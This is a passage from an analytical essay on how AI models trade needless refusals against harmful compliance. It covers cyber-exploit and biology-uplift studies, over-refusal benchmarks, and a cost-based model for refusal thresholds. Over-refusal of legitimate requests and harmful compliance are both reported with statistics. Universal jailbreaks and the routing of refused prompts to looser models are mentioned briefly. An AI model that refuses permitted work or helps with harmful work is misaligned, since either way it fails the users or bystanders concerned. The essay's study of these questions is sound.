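| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 245 | 98.0% |

Opus 5 gained at least partial control of the program in 87.2% of its trials, slightly behind Mythos 5's 90.0%. It usually came close to full control but didn't achieve it. An attacker needs full control, so a fairly small gain in skill can make a model's answer much more useful to them.

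If these rates carried over to real requests, Mythos 5.1 would have to comply with attackers about 47% less often than Opus 5 to give them the same number of working exploits. But on Anthropic's general test of harmful requests, Mythos 5.1 complied more often than Opus 5, mainly because of the questions about drugs.

The rates would not carry over directly, because the test removed the browser's process sandbox, a barrier that confines a compromised page, along with other defences, and supplied crashes that another model had already found. The success rate was much lower in an internal Anthropic test without that help. The test was based on OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds random inputs to open-source software to find crashes. Anthropic gave models roughly 830 starting points in fully patched programs and no clues about specific flaws. Mythos 5.1 achieved the top grade, hijacking the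 program's flow of control, on 17 of them (about 2%), compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5.

Three weeks after Mythos 5.1, its most restricted model, Anthropic released the less restricted Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in the system card, though Anthropic saw no sign that it could develop novel offensive capabilities.

### A laboratory trial that found no clear uplift

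The evidence from biology fits this view less well. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices do the physical work of making a virus. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with minimal laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had the internet without AI. The models ran with their safety classifiers off, so filters can't explain a weak result.

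For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks modelled reverse genetics, or building a virus from its known genetic sequence. They made a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five with only the internet (6.6%). A model that had outscored experts on written tests apparently didn't help beginners do the lab work.

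But nine successes are too few to support that conclusion. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

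Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one, but it makes a very large effect unlikely for those models and users.

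The trial also covered only part of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they never combined the separate tasks into one project. That makes real weapons work harder than the trial. But a determined attacker might have more training than an undergraduate, or more than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

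### Bad advice or unskilled hands

How far the result applies to 2026 models depends on why people failed. If the barrier was manual skill, a better chatbot would not have helped much. Two findings fit this explanation. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model, and people who used the models more did no better in cell culture.

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans worked with a team from SecureBio and RAND to review the participants' chats and notebooks, and found a different problem. To assemble the DNA, participants first had to choose the right fragments from a set of 17, which requires reading sequences but no manual skill. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the trial had recorded 56 as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered several fragments that happened to include the right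 ones. By their last attempt, 27 of the 60 were using the wrong fragments, and four more had the right fragments but the wrong assembly method.

Only 29 people had a chance of succeeding at the hands-on part, and 12 of them did, a success rate of 41% rather than the 21% implied by the original count. Some of the other 27 would surely have failed at it anyway, but the hands-on part was still less of a barrier than it had seemed, and the models' advice was more of one.

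Advice is the part that improves with capability. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope much better with badly written prompts. They expect future trials to find more uplift. They base this forecast on chat transcripts and have not tested novices using 2026 models in a lab, so the trial doesn't show that current models are harmless when novices use them, and it is little help in estimating how dangerous they are.

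People with some training probably gain more already. Anthropic paired two plant pathologists and three microbiologists from outside the field, all PhD-level, with specialists in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The pathologists' plans scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell them from the microbiologists' plans, and the best microbiologist beat one of the pathologists on every measure. Seven of the nine participants said they couldn't have done the task without the model. This evidence is suggestive at most, because there were only five teams and none worked unaided. But it fits what Anthropic's testers saw elsewhere, where people who knew how to challenge the model caught its errors and others carried them forward.

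### Whether the help is available elsewhere

Refusing to share information protects nobody if any library has it, and critics of refusals often say this is true of most dangerous knowledge. They have a point about known pathogens. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* notes that recipes for biological agents are already widely available. It explains that the harder part is knowing why a delicate experiment failed and how to fix it.

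Researchers can test whether the internet supplies that kind of help by letting one group use the internet and another use both the internet and AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, did this with computer-based tasks, such as troubleshooting questions and design problems, on which participants could spend up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also outscored experts who had the internet but no AI on three of the four tests with expert scores.

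The groups were small, with ten people from outside science and 47 with technical backgrounds. But the lower end of the interval is still well above 1, so the internet was no substitute for the models on this kind of problem. On a test of practical virology, novices with AI scored 28%, above the experts' 22% but well below the 55% to 61% that recent models scored alone. People may close some of that gap by getting better at using the models. The safeguards of the time did little to keep dual-use information from participants, 89.6% of whom reported little difficulty in getting it.

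In computer security, the reply that people could look the information up anyway fails when a model finds flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. According to CNA, 588 of the vulnerabilities were previously unknown.

A stronger version of the reply is that the other source may be another model. Business Standard reports that one of Anthropic's biology cases involved an intermediary platform that automatically sent any prompt Claude rejected to models with looser safeguards. If those models are as good, Claude's refusal delays the user by only a second or two. So how much a refusal achieves depends on the developer's lead over its rivals. That lead can be real. According to Help Net Security, an unnamed security firm told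 Anthropic that every other frontier model it had tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. But the lead can also be short, as when Opus 5.5 caught up with Mythos 5.1 in three weeks, though both models come from the same company.

### Whether the benefits grow as fast

Better answers also help honest users more. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Cyber with finding 81 previously unknown Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated as high severity, and Mozilla has begun releasing fixes. OpenAI also sent Linux maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Help Net Security that Mythos 5.2 had found roughly twice as many bugs as Mythos 5.1, and that each round of scanning with Claude had left "fewer, subtler bugs to find".

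His second remark is the best argument against the sharpening view. If a piece of software has a limited number of flaws that a model can find, defenders who search first can find and fix many of them, leaving fewer for an attacker with an equally good model. This requires defenders to get the model first, maintainers to keep up with the reports, and users to install the updates. The flaws in the Firefox 147 test already had patches, so exploits for them would threaten users who had not yet updated.

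Benefits and dangers can also grow at different rates. In Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, three models found flaws about equally often (in 79.4% of trials for Opus 5, 80.0% for Mythos 5 and 78.7% for Mythos 5.1), but they differed much more in turning a flaw into full control. Maintainers mostly need to find flaws, while attackers need working exploits, which penetration testers also use legitimately. The improvement over those releases therefore favoured attackers. Later improvements may have favoured maintainers again. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, and Opus 5.5, with safeguards disabled, rediscovered 81.3%.

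The conflict would remain even if the benefits did keep pace exactly. When a weaker model refused the administrator, she lost only a poor attempt at an exploit, but a refusal now may deprive her of one that shows her servers are vulnerable. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of GPT-5.6 completed 1.5% of requests about exploit chains, bypassing authentication and gaining higher privileges, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version for vetted professionals, completed 95%, according to Help Net Security. Without approval, a legitimate user therefore has access to almost none of what the stronger model can do in this area. Over-refusal and harmful compliance both do more harm as models become more capable, and which error a developer should fear more depends on who is likely to be asking.

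Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* covers a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. The practical barrier that slowed Hong's novices seems to slow professionals too, and removing it would help both groups. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory, where it designed more than 36,000 reactions over six rounds and cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab*, people only prepared, loaded and unloaded the materials. A novice with access to such a laboratory would need much less manual skill, although the laboratory's owner would have a chance to check what the novice was making.

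## The case that training choices matter more than capability

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo became less cautious with each update, while Google's Gemini models became more cautious. On the hard subset of harmless prompts in OR-Bench, Cui and colleagues found that the three successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo they tested refused 57.4%, 38.4% and 12.7%. The third version was also less safe, refusing only 62% of harmful prompts. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused 9.7% of the same harmless prompts, while Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 88.0% and was significantly safer. If technical progress alone decided how cautious models are, both companies' models should have changed in the same direction.

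A third view of the trade-off, based on differences like this, is that a model's position between caution and compliance is mostly its developer's decision. Capability affects how well a model can recognise a dangerous request, but not what it does next. A model that fully understands the administrator's request for an exploit still has to answer or refuse, and it learns which from the examples and rewards its developer chose. Developers have different customers and worries, so they choose differently. On this view, you can infer little about either of a model's error rates from its capability.

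### Changing the training of one model

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that start with one model and vary only its safety training or instructions. In *DataRx* (2026), researchers further trained three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, on school mathematics problems mixed with different proportions of safety examples. Mixtures that made a model harder to attack generally also made it refuse more of the harmless prompts in XSTest. But in some cases extra safety data made attacks succeed more often, possibly because the examples covered too few kinds of risk.

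The wording of safety examples matters as well as their number. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on refusal statements, rationales, or both. At every training set size tested (256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 safety examples), the models trained only on rationales refused the fewest harmless prompts.

A developer can also shift the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness without any training. When Cui and colleagues gave four models a system prompt telling them to be helpful and safe, all four refused more harmful prompts and more harmless ones. How much helpfulness they lost depended on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused around 35% more of the harmful prompts and 55% more of the harmless ones. Mistral Large did better, refusing around 20% more of the harmful prompts and only 10% more of the harmless ones.

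Some developers deliberately make models less cautious. *Code Red!* (Al-Kaswan, Deatc and colleagues, 2025) tested 70 models on harmful programming requests and found that versions retrained by other groups were usually more harmful than the originals. The makers of Dolphin and OpenHermes, for instance, had trained on data without refusals or moralising. These models still often gave a warning or offered something harmless, either because some of the original safety training survived or because the makers had missed some refusals when they cleaned the data.

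### An audit of 21 models

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, published by Al Hasan and Biswas in May 2026, is the broadest comparison of developers' choices. They tested 21 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on prompts from XSTest, OR-Bench, ToxiGen (hateful and harmless statements about groups of people) and BOLD (mostly harmless passages based on Wikipedia). Two other language models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, classified each of the more than 7.1 million replies as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer.

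If models simply traded one error for the other, those that refused more harmless prompts would answer fewer harmful ones, and the correlation between the two error rates would be strongly negative. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost none (r = −0.032, p = 0.89). Four models of about the same size, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, show how widely the results spread on OR-Bench:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance | Approximate Youden's J |
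|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 0.99 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 0.70 |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 0.48 |

The last column treats every safe reply to a harmful prompt as if it were a refusal.

Llama and DeepSeek seem to differ in where their developers set the threshold for refusing. Llama-3-8B refused to help plan a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech, while DeepSeek-R1-7B answered almost everything, including nearly a third of the harmful prompts. But different thresholds can't explain why Qwen refused fewer harmless prompts than Llama and also answered fewer harmful ones, or why Airavata, an Indian model, did worse than Llama on both. Those models differ in how well they distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. That could be due to better safety training, greater capability or both, and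 the audit did not measure capability separately.

Larger models mostly behaved like smaller ones from the same developer. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model still gave unsafe answers to 15.69% of the harmful prompts, while a Qwen model of the same size gave none. Both rarely refused harmless prompts (0.17% for Qwen and 0.13% for DeepSeek). Even the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with harmful prompts about a hundred times less often than the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, so the choice of developer mattered far more here than a fourfold difference in size.

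The evidence that model families keep a consistent character across generations is weaker than the audit's summary suggests. On ToxiGen, over-refusal rose from 6.62% for Llama-2-7B to 17.08% for Llama-3-8B, then fell to 8.61% for Llama-3.1-8B. On OR-Bench, the later Llama-3.3-70B refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts and complied with 4.36% of harmful ones, so it looks more like a permissive model than a cautious Llama. The difference between the Llama and Qwen families was also not statistically significant for either error (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance), which is unsurprising with so few generations.

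The errors were also uneven across subjects. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of harmless ToxiGen prompts that mentioned Jewish people, and Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Attacks on disabled people were more likely to succeed, and Airavata gave unsafe replies to 8.99% of the prompts about mental disability. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that safety datasets concentrate on the most publicly discussed groups, though they couldn't check the data. If they are right, some needless refusals are an unintended result of which examples developers happened to collect.

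These comparisons could also depend on which model judges harmful compliance. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was 0.11% under one judge and 1.12% under the other. The main results use Llama-3.3-70B as the judge, which was also one of the models tested. Changing the judge probably wouldn't reverse a gap as large as the one between Qwen and DeepSeek, but it could easily reorder models whose rates are near zero.

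### Why another benchmark found a strong trade-off

Cui and colleagues had found the opposite. Across 32 models from eight families, those that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Because both rates count refusals, a positive correlation indicates a trade-off. They concluded that in most models, greater safety simply comes with more over-refusal.

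Cui and colleagues compared refusals of harmless prompts with refusals of harmful ones, so a general reluctance to answer raised both rates, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas compared refusals of harmless prompts with unsafe answers to harmful ones. A model that gives harmless advice in response to a harmful prompt counts as safe in their audit but as failing to refuse on OR-Bench. Models that respond this way weaken the link between refusing harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to harmful ones.

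The choice of models also affects whether a trade-off appears. OR-Bench tested 32 models, mostly from large developers, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. If such models recognise harm about equally well and differ mainly in their thresholds for refusing, they will line up along a single trade-off. The audit added models from smaller and regional developers, whose skill varies much more. This variation hides the effect of thresholds, because a weak model can frequently refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones, while a strong model can avoid both errors.

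OR-Bench's prompts may exaggerate the pattern. The correlation is based on the hard subset, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the way that subset was selected amplifies the results. They recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use. The audit's narrow margins of error suggest that it used all 80,000 prompts.

The audit's result also depends heavily on one model. Airavata's over-refusal rate is more than three times the next highest, and its harmful compliance is also high. Removing it from the published results table, which lists 22 models instead of 21, changes the correlation from about zero to roughly −0.4, the direction expected from a trade-off. Ranking the models, as Cui and colleagues did, gives about −0.3 even with Airavata included. With so few models, neither figure is clearly different from zero, but neither supports the audit's conclusion that the two errors are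 effectively independent.

Even if the two error rates were truly uncorrelated across models, a developer would still face the trade-off. Zero correlation would mean that knowing one of a model's error rates doesn't help predict the other, but making a particular model more cautious could still change how it handles harmless requests. In the experiments with system prompts and safety data, it usually led the model to refuse more of them.

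### What studies of size found

Researchers have studied for years whether larger models are safer. They use size as a stand-in for capability because it is often public and easy to compare. It is an imperfect stand-in, since a recent small model can be better at many tasks than an older large one.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, compared Anthropic models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters under four safety treatments. They asked 324 crowdworkers to make the models say harmful things, without telling them which model they were talking to, and collected 38,961 attempts. A preference model then scored how harmless the replies were. The effect of size depended on the treatment:

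- Plain models, which saw one example conversation, did not become harder to attack as they grew.
- Prompted models, which saw 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation, showed no trend with size either, and were about as easy to attack as the plain ones.
- With rejection sampling, the system wrote 16 replies and kept the two that the preference model considered least harmful. These models were the hardest to attack overall, but size made no difference and they tended to be evasive.
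- Models trained with RLHF became significantly harder to attack as they grew. At 52 billion parameters they matched rejection sampling.

Size helped only the models whose training had rewarded harmlessness. This result supports the view that training choices matter more than capability, but the measurement favoured the RLHF models, since Anthropic had trained them to earn high scores from a preference model. The crowdworkers' ratings of their own success showed no clear trend with size. These ratings were not very reliable either, as reviewers agreed only moderately at best on which attacks had worked. The study did not measure how often the models refused harmless requests.

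Nine models from several developers gave a more awkward result in 2023. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *FFT*, wrapped 526 provocative questions in a jailbreak that asked for one acceptable answer and one unacceptable answer, and scored the unacceptable one for toxicity. On their scale, where 1 is least toxic, Meta's safety-trained Llama 2 chat models scored lower as they grew:

| Parameters | Llama 2 chat | Llama 2 without chat training |
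|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.838 | 0.418 |
| 13 billion | 0.807 | 0.573 |
| 70 billion | 0.735 | not tested |

Without chat training, the larger model was less toxic. The team found no consistent advantage for larger models across its tests, and suggests that because they follow instructions better, they are more likely to comply with harmful ones. This is especially likely when a jailbreak depends on following a format. Chat training doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's score, a much larger change than the difference between the smallest and largest chat models.

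Al-Kaswan and colleagues compared models of different sizes on 509 coding prompts covering malware, copyright violations and other dangerous or unfair uses of code. Larger models gave somewhat fewer harmful answers (a correlation of −0.27) and refused slightly more often (0.21). Squaring the first figure shows that size accounts for only about 7% of the variation in harmful answers. These correlations exclude closed models of unknown size. The researchers found that those models were also relatively harmless, and think including them would probably strengthen the trend.

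Al-Kaswan and colleagues point out that money could explain the trend as well as model size, since organisations that can afford to train very large models can also afford more safety work. They discarded prompts with legitimate uses and did not check whether the code worked, so their results show how willingly models answer clearly harmful requests, but not how they would handle the administrator's request.

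*SAGE* (2025) reports no apparent trend in safety with size and attributes the differences between model families to developers' priorities. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) reports that the number of parameters had no effect on refusal rates. Meta's models also show that size alone determines little, because its effect on over-refusal reversed between two of the company's model families. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, over-refusal in the Llama 2 family rose with size, from 87.4% at 7 billion parameters to 96.0% at 70 billion. In the Llama 3.1 family, it was 31.0% at 8 billion, 3.0% at 70 billion and 6.0% at 405 billion.

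These results don't contradict Bai and colleagues' finding that larger preference models handled helpfulness and harmlessness better, because that team used the same data and method for every model size. Models from different developers differ in training as well as size, and the training differences are usually large enough to hide any effect of size.

### What capability adds

When developers keep their methods roughly constant, larger models often face a milder trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Meta's team trained models on many mixtures of helpfulness and safety examples, and each mixture produced a different balance of policy violations and needless refusals. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the 8-billion-parameter models needed a higher proportion of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter ones to become about as safe. Since safety data also tends to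 increase needless refusals, a small model may lose more helpfulness in reaching the same level of safety.

*Think Before Refusal* (2025) found a similar difference in models trained to reflect on safety before answering. In both the Llama 2 and Gemma 2 families, this training reduced needless refusals more in larger models, which the paper attributes to their stronger reasoning and better use of the rationales in the training data. In Llama 2 7B, needless refusals fell consistently as the share of training examples with rationales rose from none to all in steps of 10%, while safety and general performance stayed the same. A better training method can therefore reduce needless refusals without making a model less safe, even when the model is small.

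The audit contains some evidence of this effect. DeepSeek's harmful compliance fell by almost half between its 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, and its over-refusal fell too. Both errors were also lower for Qwen-2.5-32B than for Qwen-2.5-7B. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that scaling makes a model family more precise without changing its basic character. This conclusion fits the evidence better than the claim that capability is irrelevant. Capability can widen the range of results a developer can reach, but the developer still decides where in that range to put the model. The fall in both errors between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5 is consistent with this.

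Most of this evidence comes from models far below the current frontier. The audit's largest model had 72 billion parameters, and most had between 7 and 9 billion. Newer and larger models still differ by developer. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compares four of them on Chinese safety questions. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and MiniMax-M2.5 gave substantially fewer unsafe answers than DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, but they also refused much more often than DeepSeek-V3.2, both overall and on an approximate measure of over-refusal. In biology, Weidener and colleagues found refusal rates up to 94.5 percentage points apart on identical prompts, though the spread came mainly from one provider.

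Safeguards at the frontier vary as well. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers leading models released between 2022 and October 2025. According to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, the report found that more capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards. AISI found a universal jailbreak, a general way around the safety rules, for every system it tested. But in one comparison between model generations, the time needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours, according to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. These results concern resistance to attack, and a system that resists well could still refuse many harmless requests.

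Developers' training choices depend partly on what their models can do, though the third view tends to treat choice and capability as separate. Anthropic, for example, placed wider restrictions on biology questions for its newer models. Capability can therefore predict how cautious a system will be, because it influences the precautions the developer takes. The audit was unlikely to detect this effect because most of the models it tested were too weak to give their developers much reason to take such precautions.

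## How accuracy and stakes combine in one decision

A more capable model may recognise harmful requests better, but its mistakes may also do more damage. Its developer has to decide how suspicious a request must look before the model refuses it. A short calculation combines the model's accuracy, the damage from its mistakes and this refusal threshold to show when better recognition makes up for higher stakes.

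### The point at which refusing pays

Take a single request that a model can either answer in full or refuse. Let B be the benefit of answering if the request is harmless, and H the harm of answering if it is harmful. Refusing counts as zero in both cases. If p is the probability that the request is harmful, the average value of answering is

(1 − p) × B − p × H

Suppose an answer has probability p of being harmful, a harmful answer does damage H, and a harmless one does good B. The expected value of answering is (1 − p)B − pH, which is positive when p is below B/(B + H), so the model should answer below that point and refuse above it. If H is 1,000 times B, the break-even probability is 1 in 1,001.

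Although refusal is set at zero, B accounts for the downside of refusing a harmless request. B is the difference in value between answering that request and refusing it, so it already includes the work that goes undone and the user's annoyance. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, illustrates this kind of baseline with bank loans. A bank that turns an applicant away has the same amount of money whether or not he would have repaid, so refusal should have the same value in both cases. Elkan also points out that a card company can be right to block a large payment that is probably legitimate. Similarly, a model can be right to refuse someone who is probably a vaccine researcher.

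Anthropic uses similar reasoning in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave. Many people send Claude the same message, so the constitution treats its responses as policies and suggests imagining 1,000 different users behind each message. If they ask which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed, most are curious or worried about safety and the answer is easy to find, so Claude should probably give it. Other tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million could do harm with the result. Under the expected-cost rule, declining in that case is justified only if H is at least about a million times B. The constitution also allows for tasks that Claude should carry out even if most of the people asking intend harm, which is justified only if H is smaller than B.

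Besides expected cost, the constitution gives weight to whether Claude caused the harm directly and whether somebody deceived it. It also counts legal and reputational damage to Anthropic as harm, so the H that a developer uses may differ from the harm to everyone else.

### Adding a suspicion score

The rule requires a probability, which a model has to estimate from the text of the request. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, describes how to make a yes-or-no decision from uncertain evidence. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces it with the example of someone on a foggy street who hears what might be footsteps. The theory represents all the evidence as a single number, which tends to be higher when somebody is there but varies from one occasion to the next.

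For an assistant, the number is a suspicion score. Suppose the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of harmful requests follow a curve of the same width centred on d, measured in standard deviations. Then d measures discrimination, or how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of request. At d = 0 the curves coincide, so the score doesn't distinguish them at all. The model refuses any request that scores above a threshold t.

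The best threshold follows in three steps, where π is the share of requests that are harmful:

1. Before the model reads a request, the odds that it is harmful are π/(1 − π).
2. A score of x multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common that score is among harmful requests than among harmless ones. For these two curves the ratio is e^(dx − d²/2).
3. Refusing pays once the resulting odds exceed B/H, which is the break-even point from before expressed as odds.

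Solving for the score at which the odds equal B/H gives

t = d/2 + ln[(1 − π)B/(πH)]/d

The first term, d/2, lies midway between the two curves. The second term moves the threshold up when harmful requests are rare and down when they are dangerous. Landy describes how rarity and danger pull airport baggage screeners in opposite directions. Bombs are very rare, which is a reason to search few bags, but missing one is a disaster. An assistant has the same problem with requests about weapons.

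Discrimination also affects how far the threshold should move, because the second term is divided by d. *"Utilizing" Signal Detection Theory* (Lynn and Barrett, 2014) compares this to crossing a cluttered room barefoot. People walk more cautiously in the dark, even though there are just as many obstacles and they hurt just as much to step on. Similarly, a model that is bad at telling harmful requests from harmless ones should lean further towards refusing when the stakes are high.

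*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 models under eight kinds of system prompt and found average values of d from about 2.25 to 2.46. The benchmark prompts had fixed labels, so d would probably be lower for requests like the administrator's.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. One request in 1,001 is harmful (π = 1/1001), and the model always uses the best threshold. The loss is the benefit users miss through needless refusals plus the harm from harmful answers.

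| d | B | H | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered | Loss per 1,001 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 317 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,000 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 134 |
| 3 | 1 | 100,000 | 51% | 0.12% | 634 |
| about 4.9 | 1 | 100,000 | 6.7% | 0.04% | 102 |
| 3 | 100 | 100,000 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 13,361 |

At first, harmful requests are 1,000 times rarer than harmless ones and 1,000 times more consequential. These ratios cancel out, so the threshold sits midway between the curves. Raising d from 2 to 3 cuts both error rates by more than half, which fits the expectation that capability eases the trade-off.

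If H then rises to 100,000, the model should refuse 51% of harmless requests. That is about three times the original model's rate, even though this model classifies requests more accurately. People who expect capability to sharpen the trade-off worry about this outcome. To bring refusals back down to 6.7%, d would have to reach about 4.9, an increase nearly twice as large as the one from 2 to 3.

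Improving accuracy still helps more when the stakes are high. At H = 100,000, a model with d = 2 should refuse 90% of harmless requests. Its loss would be about 952, only slightly less than the 1,000 it would lose by refusing everyone. Raising d to 3 would prevent refusals for 39 of every 100 legitimate users, compared with nine at the lower stakes.

The last row also raises B a hundredfold, so answers become more useful to honest people by the same factor as they become more dangerous, and refusals fall back to 6.7%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H, so the effect of capability on refusals depends both on whether benefits grow as fast as harms and on how accurately the model reads requests.

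### Two meanings of a shrinking tension

People who say the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness is shrinking may mean that models should refuse a smaller share of harmless requests, or that the total loss from refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones is falling. That share and the total loss can move in opposite directions.

Elkan notes that multiplying every cost by the same positive number leaves the best decisions unchanged, so the last row of the table has the same refusal rate as the second, although its loss is 100 times as large. Between the first row and the last, refusals fall from 15.9% to 6.7% while the loss grows from 317 to 13,361. Each user whose request is among the 6.7% loses 100 times as much as before, as do the victims of each harmful answer, although someone judging only by the refusal rate would say that the tension had eased.

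Conversely, legitimate users can meet more refusals while errors do less damage overall. With d = 4, B = 1 and H = 100,000, the model should refuse 19.8% of harmless requests, which is more than in the first row, but the loss is lower, at 279.

A larger loss doesn't necessarily make the model worse to have. In the last row, its answers produce a net benefit of about 86,600 per 1,001 requests, compared with 866 in the second row. But these totals combine gains and losses that fall on different people. The administrator gets the working exploit, while someone else's exploit harms companies and customers who never used the model. Giving extra weight to harm done to bystanders means using a larger H, which leads to more refusals.

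Youden's J doesn't capture either meaning. It gives equal weight to the two error rates, but *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that this is not the same as treating individual errors as equally bad. Choosing the threshold with the highest J implies that a harmful answer is a certain number of times as bad as a needless refusal, and that number depends on how common harmful requests are rather than on how much damage the answer would do. If one request in 1,001 is harmful, the harmful answer is treated as 1,000 times as bad, and if one in 101 is harmful, as 100 times as bad.

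Choosing a threshold by J instead of by loss matters most on dangerous subjects. With d = 3 and H = 100,000, the threshold with the highest J (0.87) refuses 6.7% of harmless requests and has a loss of about 6,750. The threshold with the lowest loss (634) has a J of 0.48. So a developer who sets a sensible threshold for questions about weapons may get a low J, even though the model distinguishes harmful from harmless questions well.

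Judging a model by its number of correct decisions would be worse still. A model that never refused would handle 99.9% of these requests correctly, because so few of them are harmful. With d = 3, a model using the threshold that makes the fewest errors would answer 79% of the harmful requests. In a milder simulation by Lynn and Barrett, where the two kinds of error were weighted differently, the most valuable threshold gave correct decisions 82% of the time, compared with 84% for the most accurate one.

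### Requests that read exactly alike

According to the formula, a large enough d can make needless refusals as rare as anyone likes. This result depends on the bell curves, under which some harmless requests always score low enough to be reassuring. But the administrator and the intruder may send the same words, in which case no score based on those words can separate them.

Suppose 10% of harmful requests are identical to harmless ones and the model classifies all other requests correctly. If there are 10,000 harmless requests and 10 harmful ones, one of the harmful requests is identical to a harmless one. With B = 1 and H = 100,000, answering it does 100,000 units of harm, while answering all 10,000 harmless requests provides only 10,000 units of benefit. Refusing every request of that form is therefore better, even if every harmless request takes that form, and improving the model's ability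 to read requests can't change this.

The shared form accounts for 10% of harmful requests and at most 100% of harmless ones, so seeing it can lower the odds of harm by at most a factor of ten. At these stakes, answering is worthwhile only if the odds fall by a factor of more than 100.

Lynn and Barrett distinguish between uncertainty that comes from the observer and uncertainty that comes from the outside world. A more capable model can reduce its own uncertainty about what a request means, but it can't find information missing from the request. It may be able to ask for more context, and a developer can check who the user is.

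The result depends on the stakes as well as the wording. If H were 1,000, the one harmful request with identical wording would do 1,000 units of harm, and answering would do more good than harm if more than 1,000 of the 10,000 harmless requests had the same wording. The cut-off would be the same with H at 100,000 and B at 100. A blanket refusal therefore makes sense only where the possible harm is large compared with what legitimate users would lose.

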